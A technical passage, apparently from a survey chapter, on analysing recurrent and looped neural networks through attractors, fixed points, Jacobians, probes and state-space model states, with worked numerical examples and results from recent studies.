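| Star ratings | Yelp (130,000 per class) and Amazon (600,000), 3 or 5 classes | 2 |
| Independent labels | GoEmotions (58,000 comments before filtering), 2 labels | 2 |
| Independent labels | GoEmotions, 3 labels | About 2 |

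When the classes are unordered topics, a network needs only $N-1$ dimensions to compare the totals for $N$ classes. Its answer depends only on which total is largest, so adding the same amount to every total changes nothing, and totals of (5, 3, 2) and (4, 2, 1) are equivalent. With three classes, the slow points formed a triangle with one class at each corner. With four, they usually formed a tetrahedron. The Jacobians had a matching number of slow modes, two for three classes and three for four.

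Although star ratings run from bad to good, the networks used a plane rather than a single line, with one direction roughly representing sentiment and the other intensity. Aitken and colleagues' artificial version of the task shows why total sentiment alone isn't enough. In it, "bad" has a sentiment of −1 and an intensity of −½, and "awful" has −2 and 1. Two uses of "bad" have the same total sentiment as one "awful", but they make a two-star review rather than a one-star review.

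When labels are independent, the amount shared by all the totals matters, because a comment can express both admiration and approval, or neither. Two labels therefore need two dimensions, and three should need three, as they did in artificial data. Aitken and colleagues suspect that the three-label networks trained on real comments used fewer than three because very few of those comments had more than one label.

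The attractor's dimension could also be predicted from the training data. A singular value decomposition of the word counts for each class gave the number of independent patterns in those counts. This number matched the attractor's dimension, which is a stronger result than finding a low-dimensional plot and explaining it afterwards.

However, the match depended on the training settings. A strong penalty on large weights flattened the four-class tetrahedron into a square, and reduced the star-rating plane to a line and then to a point. With a weaker penalty than in the main analysis, the five-star Yelp networks beat a bag-of-words classifier and lost accuracy when the words were shuffled, but their slow points spread into more than two dimensions, although the two leading components still almost separated the classes. The networks with the simplest geometry were therefore those that made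 less use of word order.

### From ten classes to 100,000 tokens

Next-token prediction looks like classification with one class per token. If the rule for unordered topics held for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the network would need 99,999 slow directions, and a plot of two or three of them would be of little use. By the sampling formula given earlier, estimating that number to within 10% would take about 900,000 independent states, which would fill 360 gigabytes of storage.

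A language model's output has too few dimensions for this arrangement. Kimi K3's layers pass on 7,168 numbers. If its token scores are weighted sums of those numbers, as is usual, the scores can vary in at most 7,168 independent ways. Some readout directions would also have to be closer together. In Aitken and colleagues' networks, the readout directions for any two topics were more than 90 degrees apart (120 degrees with three classes). In 7,168 dimensions, at most 7,169 directions can all be more than 90 degrees from one another, so 100,000 tokens can't all be separated this way.

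The rule also depends on assumptions that fail for next-token prediction. A topic classifier gives one answer per text, and the right answer stays the same throughout, whereas a language model gives a new answer after every token. After "San", it should favour "Francisco", but once "Francisco" has appeared, that evidence no longer applies. A network that stored that evidence on an attractor would keep predicting "Francisco".

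Evidence about the next token can't just be added up either, because a running total is the same for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", although the two sentences call for different continuations. Aitken and colleagues wrote that adding up evidence can't solve language modelling, though it may be one component of the solution. They also had to balance the two GoEmotions labels to get a clear match with the artificial data, whereas some tokens are far more common than others. If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the most common of 100,000 tokens appears 100,000 times as often as the rarest.

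The star ratings suggest a less discouraging possibility: dimension may depend on how many underlying quantities determine the answers. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) developed a theory of this kind in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*. In their task, each trial has a hidden position in a space of $D$ dimensions. The network receives noisy, distorted readings of the position and has to answer many yes-or-no questions at once. When $D = 2$, each question is which side of a random line the position is on.

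They proved that a network whose answers are the best possible probabilities must encode an estimate of the position if there are at least $D$ questions and their boundaries point in enough different directions. Each probability depends on the distance to one boundary, and in a plane, signed distances to two non-parallel lines fix a point. Further questions add no new dimensions. The noise is necessary because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and the distances would be lost. The recurrent networks they trained on two hidden variables formed a two-dimensional attractor.

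By analogy, the probabilities of 100,000 tokens might depend on far fewer than 99,999 variables. But the hidden position in this theory stays fixed throughout a trial, while the situation a text describes keeps changing. There is also no agreed list of the variables behind ordinary text, so the theory doesn't give a number for language models.

### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Harder tasks may help the analyst. Under Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, fewer models can meet the demands of a harder task, so the models that succeed should be more alike. Suppose there are 1,000 possible mechanisms and each requirement rules out 60% of those remaining. One requirement leaves 400 mechanisms, and five leave about 10. If language is demanding enough, separately trained language models might share much of their mechanism.

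Huang and colleagues tested the principle on the tasks from their study of width, with 50 networks of 128 units per condition. They made each task harder by adding independent input and output channels, so that a flip-flop network, for example, had to store more bits. On all four tasks, adding channels made the networks' dynamics more alike and their errors on longer trials less variable, but their weights became less alike.

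Two of the problems with the width comparison don't arise here. All the networks had the same number of weights, so dividing by that number can't have produced the trend. Adding channels did leave fewer units per channel, but narrower networks were less alike in the width experiments, so a shortage of units probably doesn't explain why the dynamics converged.

Huang and colleagues suggest that weights differ more on harder tasks because good solutions are more isolated and further apart. They also suggest that task difficulty interacts with feature learning, which likewise made dynamics more alike and weights less alike. An analyst who compared only weights would conclude that harder tasks lead to more varied networks, even though the networks' dynamics become more alike.

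The main limitation is that tasks were made harder mainly by adding channels, which repeats the same simple task. A network that stores six bits, for example, does the same thing six times. A mechanism that works for one copy can still work for a second, unless the network runs short of capacity or the copies interfere with each other. Huang and colleagues also made the task of comparing two pulses harder in other ways. They lengthened the delay and, separately, required the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. Both changes had the same effects as adding channels, and the extra output also led to additional line attractors. This is better evidence for the principle, but it comes from a single task that is still far simpler than continuing a text.

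Even if the principle holds for language, it predicts only that different networks will use the same mechanism, which could still be too complicated for anyone to describe.

### Fifteen tasks in one network

Training one network on several different tasks is a more demanding test than training it on copies of the same task. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained single networks, mostly of 128 or 256 units, on 15 tasks involving memory, categories and decisions. Part of the input specified the task. In MemoryPro, for example, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, while in MemoryAnti it had to respond in the opposite one.

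Fixed points were still useful, but one list of them was no longer enough. Each trial has several periods, such as seeing the stimulus, remembering it and responding, and the input is constant within each. Driscoll and colleagues searched for fixed points separately for each input. They then checked whether two periods or tasks, $A$ and $B$, used the same structure by moving gradually from one input to the other:

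$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,u_A + \alpha\,u_B$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and repeated the search at each step. They counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly and kept the same stability. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring attractor that stored the response direction. The network used the same ring in the memory and response periods, but the ring rotated between them so that the readout could detect the stored direction only during the response period.

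Driscoll and colleagues call such reusable pieces dynamical motifs. Two category tasks shared a pair of stable points, one per category, and an unstable point that pushed the state away from the boundary between categories. They detected no shared motifs in other pairs of tasks, where the relevant fixed point jumped partway through the change from one input to the other. They acknowledge that a different path between the inputs might still have connected the fixed points on either side of the jump.

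Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also reused motifs, so sharing didn't result from a lack of units. The arrangement of the fixed points did vary. Researchers have checked few other findings in this line of work at a larger width.

Driscoll and colleagues surveyed all 15 tasks by replacing plots with a table of how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period of each task. Sorting the table revealed clusters of units that were active in similar computations. Switching off one cluster impaired the tasks that needed a delayed response and left the others unaffected. In networks of tanh units, the clusters didn't correspond to individual units, so an analyst who looked only for specialised units would have missed them.

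*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* points out that fixed-point analysis works on these networks because their inputs stay constant for a while, which is not true of text. Text would also require too many comparisons. Fifteen tasks make 105 pairs, while the roughly 160,000 tokens in Kimi K3's vocabulary make about 12.8 billion, and each pair would need about 20 searches.

Newer methods reduce the manual work but don't eliminate it. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) describes a measure that shows where changing the input alters how the 15-task network learns. Showing that two tasks share a motif would still require analysing each task separately. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) compares how small disturbances spread through a 256-unit network during each task. Disturbances followed pathways that lasted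 through the delay in memory tasks, but had more local effects in tasks that required an immediate reaction.

Disturbing a network can reveal connections that its trajectories and eigenvalues don't show. The two matrices compared earlier, with 0.5 on the diagonal and either 10 or 0 in the corner, have the same eigenvalues and give the same path from $(1, 0)$. But disturbing the second unit affects the first only if the corner entry is 10. If the two units belonged to different motifs, neither that path nor the eigenvalues would show the connection between them.

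### A network that plans ahead

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and success requires planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains a recurrent network that learned to play by trial and error over 2 billion moves, without being given a planning algorithm.

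The network has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a 10-by-10 map of the board, so the hidden state contains 9,600 numbers, not counting the memory cells. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the network solves more levels when given extra steps to process the board before its first move. These steps seem to let it complete a plan instead of hastily pushing a box and making the level unsolvable.

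A few principal components would summarise such plans poorly, because the playable area has 64 squares and a plan may assign any of four directions to each, which makes 256 possible entries. Taufeeque and colleagues instead inspected all 96 channels by eye. Many had a simple meaning. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel meant that the network planned to push a box right from that square. The researchers classed 59 channels as path channels and couldn't interpret 21 of the others.

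They then read the planning method from the weights. Some weights start a path at each box and each target. Others extend these paths one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and erases it, so the network can try another route. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

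Interventions supported this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Erasing the 37 other channels in the same way caused a 10.5% drop. Part of this difference arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a 41.3% drop. After studying the weights, the researchers also multiplied the path-extending ones by 1.4, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks trained from different seeds.

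Recording the hidden states, testing explanations by intervention and comparing seeds all carried over to this task. Labelled channels replaced PCA, and reading the weights directly replaced fixed points and linearisation. These replacements worked partly because each channel is laid out like the board and the same weights apply at every square, so a rule found at one square holds nearly everywhere. A language model's state has no such layout, and inspecting 96 channels by eye is much easier than inspecting 7,168 unlabelled values in each of 93 layers.

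### What diagnostic classifiers show

When researchers cannot map a network's hidden states directly, they often train a small classifier to extract a chosen variable from them. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) called this a diagnostic classifier in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They argued that, unlike most visualisation methods, it scales from toy tasks to large networks with real data.

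In their own example, they trained a GRU with only 15 units to work out expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading one symbol at a time. They considered whether it might finish each bracket separately and combine the results later, or keep a running total for the whole expression. After the 3, the value inside the current bracket is 2 − 3 = −1, while the running total is 5 − (2 − 3) = 6.

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear models to predict the running total and the bracket values from the hidden state. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running total and 0.52 with the bracket values. The network therefore seemed to keep something like a running total. The match was poor for expressions with brackets nested to the right, such as 5 − (2 + (3 − 1)), and the running-total strategy doesn't explain why.

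Linear classifiers remain computationally practical on large networks, since a classifier for a 4,096-unit state has only 4,097 weights. But a larger state also makes it easier for the classifier to fit labels that have no real relation to the state. With $n$ units, a linear classifier has about an even chance of perfectly separating $2n$ random points with random labels, which means 30 points for 15 units and 8,192 for 4,096 units. Testing the classifier on new examples detects this overfitting.

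Testing a classifier on new examples doesn't show whether the network uses the variable the classifier detects. Suppose 100 units carry the same signal with equal amounts of independent noise, but only one of them affects the output. The best linear classifier weights all 100 equally. If the analyst then pushes the state by 1 along the classifier's direction, the unit that affects the output moves by only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Wide networks can contain more of these redundant copies, so accurate classifiers may give poor directions for interventions.

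Sokoban allows a direct comparison because earlier researchers had used linear classifiers (probes) on the same kind of network. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often changing the network's plan made it take a different action that they had chosen.

| What the researchers changed | Success for box moves | Success for agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Direction found by a probe | 82.5% | 20.7% |

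The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find representations that are predictive but not causal. That seems too strong for box moves, where the difference is within the margins of error. For agent moves, the probe did much worse. (Both scores are low partly because the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box.)

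Probes are still useful for finding where to look. In Sokoban they located plans before anyone had labelled the channels, and a probe with 135 parameters reproduced 77.9% of the decisions of an output layer with 800,000. But a probe tests only variables the analyst has thought of. In arithmetic and Sokoban the candidates are obvious, such as a running total or the next push. For a model that continues any text, an analyst could list many plausible variables, probe successfully for all of them, and still miss the one that determines the next token.

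## Fixed points in looped language models

Looped language models let researchers test fixed-point analysis directly on networks with up to billions of parameters. The input text stays the same from pass to pass, so they can run more passes and check whether the state stops changing.

### The looped block and its state

A typical model starts with a few ordinary layers, the prelude, that turn the text into a first representation $E$. The looped block then runs several times, and a few final layers, the coda, produce the prediction. With input injection, the block receives $E$ again at every pass. If the block consists of layers $B_1$ to $B_k$, one pass is

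$$H_{r+1} = S(H_r, E), \qquad S = B_k \circ \cdots \circ B_1$$

The state $H_r$ is a matrix with one row per token and one column per feature. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model with 6,144 features, it contains about 6.1 million numbers. A fixed point is a whole matrix that the block leaves unchanged. It is specific to one text, and changing a word generally changes it.

In these models a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A small change to one row therefore affects only that row and the rows below it, and the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian are just those of each token's own block. This allows an analyst to check stability one token at a time, but the eigenvalues leave out how tokens affect each other. Take two tokens with one feature each and

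$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 10 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but moving the first token by 1 moves the second by 10 at the next pass. A token can be stable by this test and still move far while earlier tokens settle.

### Three models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (April 2026), Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues ran four trained models for 128 loops on 256 school maths problems from GSM8K. Retrofitted Llama is an ordinary language model whose developers turned its middle layers into a loop.

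| Model | Parameters | Looped layers | Loops in training | Input injection | Over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Parcae | 770 million | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | Drifts |

The researchers measured how far each layer's state was from its value after loop 128. This distance is zero at loop 128 by definition, so only the shape of the curve is informative. If the state settles, the distance drops quickly and stays near zero. This happened for three of the models, but Ouro's state kept moving throughout.

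The distance between successive states would have been a worse test, because Ouro's steps also became small, and small steps can still add up. For example, if step $r$ has length $1/r$ and all steps point the same way, the step at loop 128 is 0.008, but the state moves 0.69 between loops 64 and 128 and another 0.69 by loop 256.

When the whole block is at a fixed point, its individual layers can still change the state. Suppose the first layer computes $0.5h + 3$ and the second computes $h - 2$. One pass gives $0.5h + 1$, which has a fixed point at 2, but within each pass the state goes from 2 to 4 and back. Applying $B_1$ to both sides of $S(H^*) = H^*$ shows that, in general, each layer's output has its own fixed point and the state cycles through them. Blayney and colleagues call these cyclic fixed points. They also proved that each layer's attention pattern, which determines how much each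 token draws on the earlier ones, must stop changing as the state settles, and their measurements agreed.

A few tokens never settle, and their states either circle ("orbits") or keep moving steadily ("sliders"). In Huginn this happened for about 0.02% of tokens, or 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's personality came before the question. Because a question has many tokens, 2.8% of questions with that description contained at least one such token. These rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye.

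### Why input injection matters

Suppose the state is a single number. If the input $x$ is injected at every step, as in $h_{r+1} = 0.5\,h_r + x$, the state settles at $2x$. Without injection, as in $h_{r+1} = 0.5\,h_r$, the input affects only the starting state, so the state settles at 0 whatever the input was. For its result to depend on the input, a loop without injection must therefore either not settle fully or have many fixed points, with the starting state determining which one it reaches, as in a flip-flop network.

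Ouro differs from the other models in several ways, so comparing the trained models can't isolate the effect of injection. Blayney and colleagues also tested the designs in untrained 12-layer models. Most settled with injection and none without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps, which rescale the state to a standard size, prevented settling even with injection, so the missing injection may not be the only reason Ouro drifts.

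To explain the effect, they write the update of one token's state as

$$x_{r+1} = A\,x_r + B\,e + \mathcal{R}(X_r, E)$$

where $A$ carries over the old state, $B\,e$ is the injected input, and $\mathcal{R}$ contains everything nonlinear. Without $\mathcal{R}$, the state is certain to settle only if the spectral radius of $A$ (the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues) is below 1. In a model without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix and its radius is exactly 1. With injection, $A$ starts as a random matrix. If its entries have standard deviation $\sigma$, its radius is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for large width $n$, which a common initialisation sets to about 0.82. This estimate becomes more accurate as the network gets wider.

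After training, the radius was 0.24 for Huginn, and for the retrofitted models it was 0.48 (Llama), 0.45 (TinyLlama) and 0.52 (OLMo-2). On its own, a factor of 0.52 per pass would shrink a displacement to about 0.5% of its original size in eight passes.

The researchers warn that the equation holds only for Parcae and the retrofitted models, because Huginn and Ouro normalise the state. Huginn's value is therefore poor evidence that it is stable. Even in the other models, the spectral radius of $A$ isn't that of the full Jacobian, which also depends on $\mathcal{R}$. For example, the update $0.5x + \tanh(x)$ has $A = 0.5$, but its slope at 0 is 1.5, so states near 0 move away from it. The opposite happens with $1.2x - 0.5\tanh(x)$, where states near 0 approach it because the slope there is 0.7, even though $A = 1.2$.

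Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Blayney and colleagues trained versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae model with $A$ replaced by a single number, $\rho$. Training used eight loops on average and at most 16. With $\rho = 0.25$, perplexity and attention patterns remained steady up to 128 loops. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, the attention patterns drifted, and perplexity rose when the number of loops exceeded the range used in training.

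These eigenvalues mean something different from those of the sentiment networks, where an eigenvalue close to 1 let the network retain information about a word for the rest of the review. In a looped model, a time constant counts passes over one text rather than words. With a radius of 0.5, the influence of the arbitrary starting state fades over these passes, but the text's influence remains because injection supplies the text again at every pass.

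### Misleading signs of convergence

The case described earlier, in which cosine similarity became very high although the state never settled, occurred in untrained pre-norm models without injection. The pre-norm design normalises each layer's input but not the running total to which each layer adds its output.

The relative step, which is the step's length divided by the state's length, can also be misleading. In the earlier example, the state is $(r, 1)$ after pass $r$ and never settles, but its relative step falls to 1% by pass 101. A researcher who treated a relative step below 2% as convergence would conclude that this state had settled by about pass 51.

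Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, defends cosine similarity for pre-norm models because the layers and the output depend only on the state's direction. In two small looped models (46 and 68 million parameters) trained with exactly two passes per block, the direction settled over further passes while the length grew. But by six passes, the larger model's loss had risen by 0.5 to 1 nat, which multiplies perplexity by 1.6 to 2.7. The state had settled into a direction that the output layer never encountered in training.

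A loop can also settle because it does very little. When Kolokolov trained a model with a random number of passes from one to six, it learned to scale down every pass after the first to between 0.1 and 0.5 of full strength. The loss was flat from two passes to eight, but all the extra passes together improved it by at most 0.09 nats. When training used two to four passes, later passes kept 0.6 to 0.9 of full strength, and the loss was the lowest of all the looped models. That loss rose by only 0.038 nats at eight passes.

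Very large activations also distort cosine similarity. If two states share one entry of 1,000 and their other 4,095 entries are unrelated numbers of size about 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.996. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes rescaling every dimension to the same variance before comparing states. After this rescaling, the similarity of Ouro's state to its final value drops sharply at the start of each loop and then recovers.

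### Sharing caches as a test

A fixed point should affect what the model does, and such effects are harder to misread than a plot of distances. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested one of these effects in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*. They are a different group from the one that studied width and solution degeneracy.

They first showed that tokens settle at different depths. In a 100-million-parameter model trained with an average of five passes, they counted a token as settled once its relative step stayed below 2%. All but two of 13,709 tokens settled within 32 passes. Some later tokens settled before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly related to the depth at which it settled (rank correlation 0.14).

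A transformer looks back at earlier tokens using a cache of numbers, called keys and values, that it stored for each of them. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each looped layer on every pass. The models in this study have one prelude layer, two looped layers and one coda layer, so five passes produce 12 sets per token. Terminal cache sharing keeps the looped layers' sets from only the last pass and uses them for every pass over a new token, which reduces the total to 4.

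Sharing the cache changes a new token's path. Normally the token's first pass reads the first-pass states of earlier tokens, but with sharing it reads their final states from the start. If the states have fixed points and every pass brings nearby states closer together, the token should still end at the same state. For example, let $h_{r+1} = 0.5\,h_r + c_r$, where $h_0 = 0$ and $c_r$ stands for what the token reads from the cache. Then $h$ approaches 2 whether $c_r$ starts at 0 and halves its distance to 1 at each pass or is 1 from the start. The two values of $h$ differ by 0.31 after five passes and by 0.00004 after 20.

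Huang and colleagues proved a general version. If each pass shrinks differences between states by a factor $\kappa < 1$, the distance from the fixed point after $R$ passes satisfies

$$\lVert h_R - h^* \rVert \;\le\; \kappa^R \lVert h_0 - h^* \rVert + \frac{\beta\,\eta}{1-\kappa}$$

where $\eta$ is the error in the cache and $\beta$ is the new token's sensitivity to it. With $\kappa = 0.5$, five passes leave 3% of the initial distance, and the cache error counts at most $2\beta$ times. With $\kappa = 0.9$, they leave 59%, and it can count $10\beta$ times.

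The table gives the GSM8K accuracy of four models with 1.6 billion parameters. Two of them learned during training how often to use each number of passes, one with a reward for variety and one without.

| Number of passes in training | Separate caches | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 50.6% | 21.2% |
| Random, averaging five | 44.1% | 47.6% |
| Learned, without the reward for variety | 47.2% | 36.5% |
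| Learned, with the reward for variety | 50.3% | 47.9% |

Sharing cut accuracy by more than half in the model trained at a fixed depth, but reduced it little or not at all in the two models with the most varied training. The loss also depends on the task. The fixed-depth model lost only 3 points on average across seven benchmarks that don't require a long written answer.

Training at many depths might help a model cope with an unfamiliar cache for reasons unrelated to fixed points, so Huang and colleagues ran a control with 100-million-parameter models that always used five passes. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to their effect in all five passes, but the control counted only the last two. The model then has to make a good prediction from whatever state it has reached, which favours states that further passes leave unchanged. Sharing the cache raised perplexity by 21.9% after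 ordinary training and by 2.9% in the control. Going from five passes to 64 raised it by 27% and 2% respectively. A model can therefore tolerate both changes without training at varied depths, although the control had a higher perplexity at five passes (22.3 instead of 20.6). When the researchers removed input injection, the control's training method failed, with a perplexity of 1,046.

Steady predictions over extra passes would have been weaker evidence of a fixed point. As Huang and colleagues point out, part of the state could change sign at every pass without affecting the output. The state would then never settle, and a cache that contained the alternating part could be wrong at every other pass.

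They also checked the theory at much higher precision, using up to 1,024 passes on 304 text excerpts. About a third of the excerpts failed the convergence checks. The rest took a median of over 100 passes to settle, and the two paths then led to nearly the same state, with a typical relative difference of $4 \times 10^{-7}$. When the cache came from only five passes, the difference was 0.27 in the model trained at a fixed depth and 0.033 in the one trained with random depths.

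The fixed-depth model passed these checks on 206 passages and the random-depth model on 191. Both therefore have fixed points for most texts, so the existence of a fixed point doesn't predict whether sharing will work. The random-depth model's advantage is that it gets close enough to its fixed point within five passes. Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

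### Training models to settle

If stability helps a model use extra loops, developers can train for it. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, May 2026) first tests one-layer models that add four-digit numbers in four passes. Normalising only inside the layer let the state grow, and accuracy fell as the number of passes increased. Normalising the running total kept the state bounded, but it settled at stable fixed points that gave wrong answers.

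Their method, STARS, uses a random number of passes and penalises a large spectral radius. Computing all the eigenvalues of such a large Jacobian is infeasible, so they estimate the radius from Jacobian-vector products. The penalty is

$$\lVert J v \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is a random vector after one multiplication by $J$, rescaled to length 1. The estimate is rough. For the two-token matrix above, starting from (1, 0) gives 1.0, twice the true radius of 0.5. That may be an advantage here, because the estimate also picks up some of the influence between tokens that the eigenvalues leave out.

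On addition, accuracy stayed at 100% for any number of passes. The harder test was fine-tuning Ouro on maths problems. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ouro with ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Ouro with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

Performance fell by 17.5 points between four loops and eight after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 8.6 points with STARS. If the state had reached a fixed point by the fourth loop, performance would not have fallen at all. Yang and colleagues therefore reduced the decline in a large pretrained model but did not give it fixed points that preserve its best performance.

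*Solve the Loop* (2026), also from May, describes Attractor Models, which build the fixed point into the model's definition. The model produces a first guess, refines it until another pass would hardly change it, and then makes a prediction.

### What the fixed points leave unexplained

The basic ideas from small networks carried over. Many looped models have fixed points, and these points and their local stability predict fairly well what extra loops will do. Listing every fixed point did not carry over, because a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ ten-token texts, each with its own fixed point or points. Running the model forward also finds only points that attract the state. If an ambiguous sentence had two stable readings with a saddle between them, these studies could have missed both the saddle and one of the readings.

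Fixed points also explain less in looped models than in small networks. In the flip-flop network, their arrangement explained how the network worked, because each stable point was a memory and the saddles controlled the transitions between memories. In a looped model, the fixed point for a text is the result of the computation, so knowing that the state settles there doesn't explain how the model reached that result.

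Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that once a looped model has reached a fixed point, skipping a pass changes nothing and the Jacobian is the same at every pass, whatever happened before. Measurements at the fixed point therefore can't show whether a model worked through many steps or found the answer at once. In 64 small looped models that had all mastered their training tasks, such measurements were unrelated to how well the models handled longer inputs.

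They instead recorded the pass at which each position's answer stopped changing. In one task, the models combined a sequence of reorderings of four objects and gave the running result at every position. Models trained with one pass per symbol solved one more position at each pass, and models trained with half as many passes solved two more. When the researchers replaced the state at one position and pass, the resulting errors spread at the same speed. This mechanism is readable, but the researchers found it in the passes before the state settled, in a task where every intermediate answer is known.

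For language models, the descriptions are coarser. Blayney and colleagues found that each loop often repeats the rough stages of an ordinary language model. They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention and correlated the pattern within one loop with that of a comparable model without loops. The correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The high value for retrofitted Llama is unsurprising because its layers came from the comparison model. Huginn settles reliably even though it does not follow the pattern.

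*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that Ouro loses an intermediate concept at the end of each loop and recomputes it in the next. In Huginn, a concept that appears by the second or third pass stays readable through all sixteen, but the injected input, not the recurrent state, sustains it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) summarises less encouraging work on Huginn. When the model has to answer without writing out its steps, its accuracy hardly changes with the number of loops, and decoding its states into words with its own output layer reveals no intermediate values. Nobody has yet used the fixed points of a looped language model to explain how it solves a maths problem.

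## Analysing the state of recurrent language models

Mamba, RWKV and hybrids that combine recurrent layers with attention read a new token at every step, as the classic networks do and looped models do not. Their update is simpler than a GRU's, which makes much of the classic analysis uninformative.

### The update and the size of the state

Each recurrent layer of such a model computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

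where $x_t$ is the layer's input for the current token, $h_t$ is its state and $y_t$ is what it reads out. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ what it writes and $C_t$ what it reads.

In Mamba, the layer uses $x_t$ to compute how much of its state to keep, what to write to it and what to read from it. The selection gate, $\Delta_t$, is a number that controls both how much the layer keeps and how strongly it writes. In simplified form, the layer keeps a fraction $e^{-\Delta_t}$ of its state and multiplies what it writes by $\Delta_t$. With a gate of 0.01, the layer keeps 99% of its state and writes almost nothing, while with a gate of 3 it keeps 5% and writes at triple strength.

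In Mamba-2, the state of each head works like a lookup table. Each token stores a value under a key, and later tokens retrieve values with a query. Suppose a head has stored 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1). Ignoring decay, the query (1, 0) returns 5. If another token then stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns 11, because the new key overlaps with (1, 0). DeltaNet layers reduce this interference by first erasing what the head already holds under the new key. With full erasure, the query would return 5.84.

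*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares several of these designs. The table gives each design's $A_t$ and its eigenvalues, assuming keys $k_t$ of length 1. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1.

| Design | $A_t$ | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | One number $a_t$ per head | $a_t$ |
| DeltaNet | $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}$ | $1-\beta_t$ along the key, 1 elsewhere |
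| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})$ | $\alpha_t(1-\beta_t)$ along the key, $\alpha_t$ elsewhere |
| RWKV-7 | A diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix | No equally simple formula |

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, give the configuration of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from NVIDIA. It has 56 layers with 128 heads each, and every head holds a 64-by-128 matrix, so the state contains

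$$56 \times 128 \times 64 \times 128 = 58{,}720{,}256$$

numbers, or 235 megabytes at four bytes each. (A short convolution in each layer also stores the last few inputs, which adds little.) Kimi K3 has 350 times as many parameters, but its recurrent state is less than twice as large. For methods that work on the state, the step from research models to deployed ones is therefore smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

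### Why the eigenvalues explain little

The following argument is a derivation from the update equation, not a published result.

Take a fixed text and join the states of all $L$ layers into one long list. Layer 1 receives only the text, so its new state depends on its own old state and on nothing else in the list. Layer 2 receives what layer 1 passes on, so its new state depends on the old states of layers 1 and 2. No layer depends on a higher one. The joint Jacobian is therefore block-triangular:

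$$J_t = \begin{pmatrix} A_t^{(1)} & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\ * & A_t^{(2)} & \cdots & 0 \\ \vdots & & \ddots & \vdots \\ * & * & \cdots & A_t^{(L)} \end{pmatrix}$$

The starred blocks can be complicated, because lower layers also influence the gates of higher ones. But if the lower layers' states don't change, neither do those gates, so each diagonal block is exactly $A_t$ for its layer. A block-triangular matrix has the same eigenvalues as its diagonal blocks, so the eigenvalues of the joint Jacobian are those of the $A_t$, whatever the starred blocks contain. The same holds over several tokens, since a product of such matrices is also block-triangular.

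The NVIDIA model's joint Jacobian would have $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ entries and at most 7,168 distinct eigenvalues, because each head contributes 8,192 copies of a single number. An analyst can read these eigenvalues directly from the gates with very little computation, but they don't show how the layers work together.

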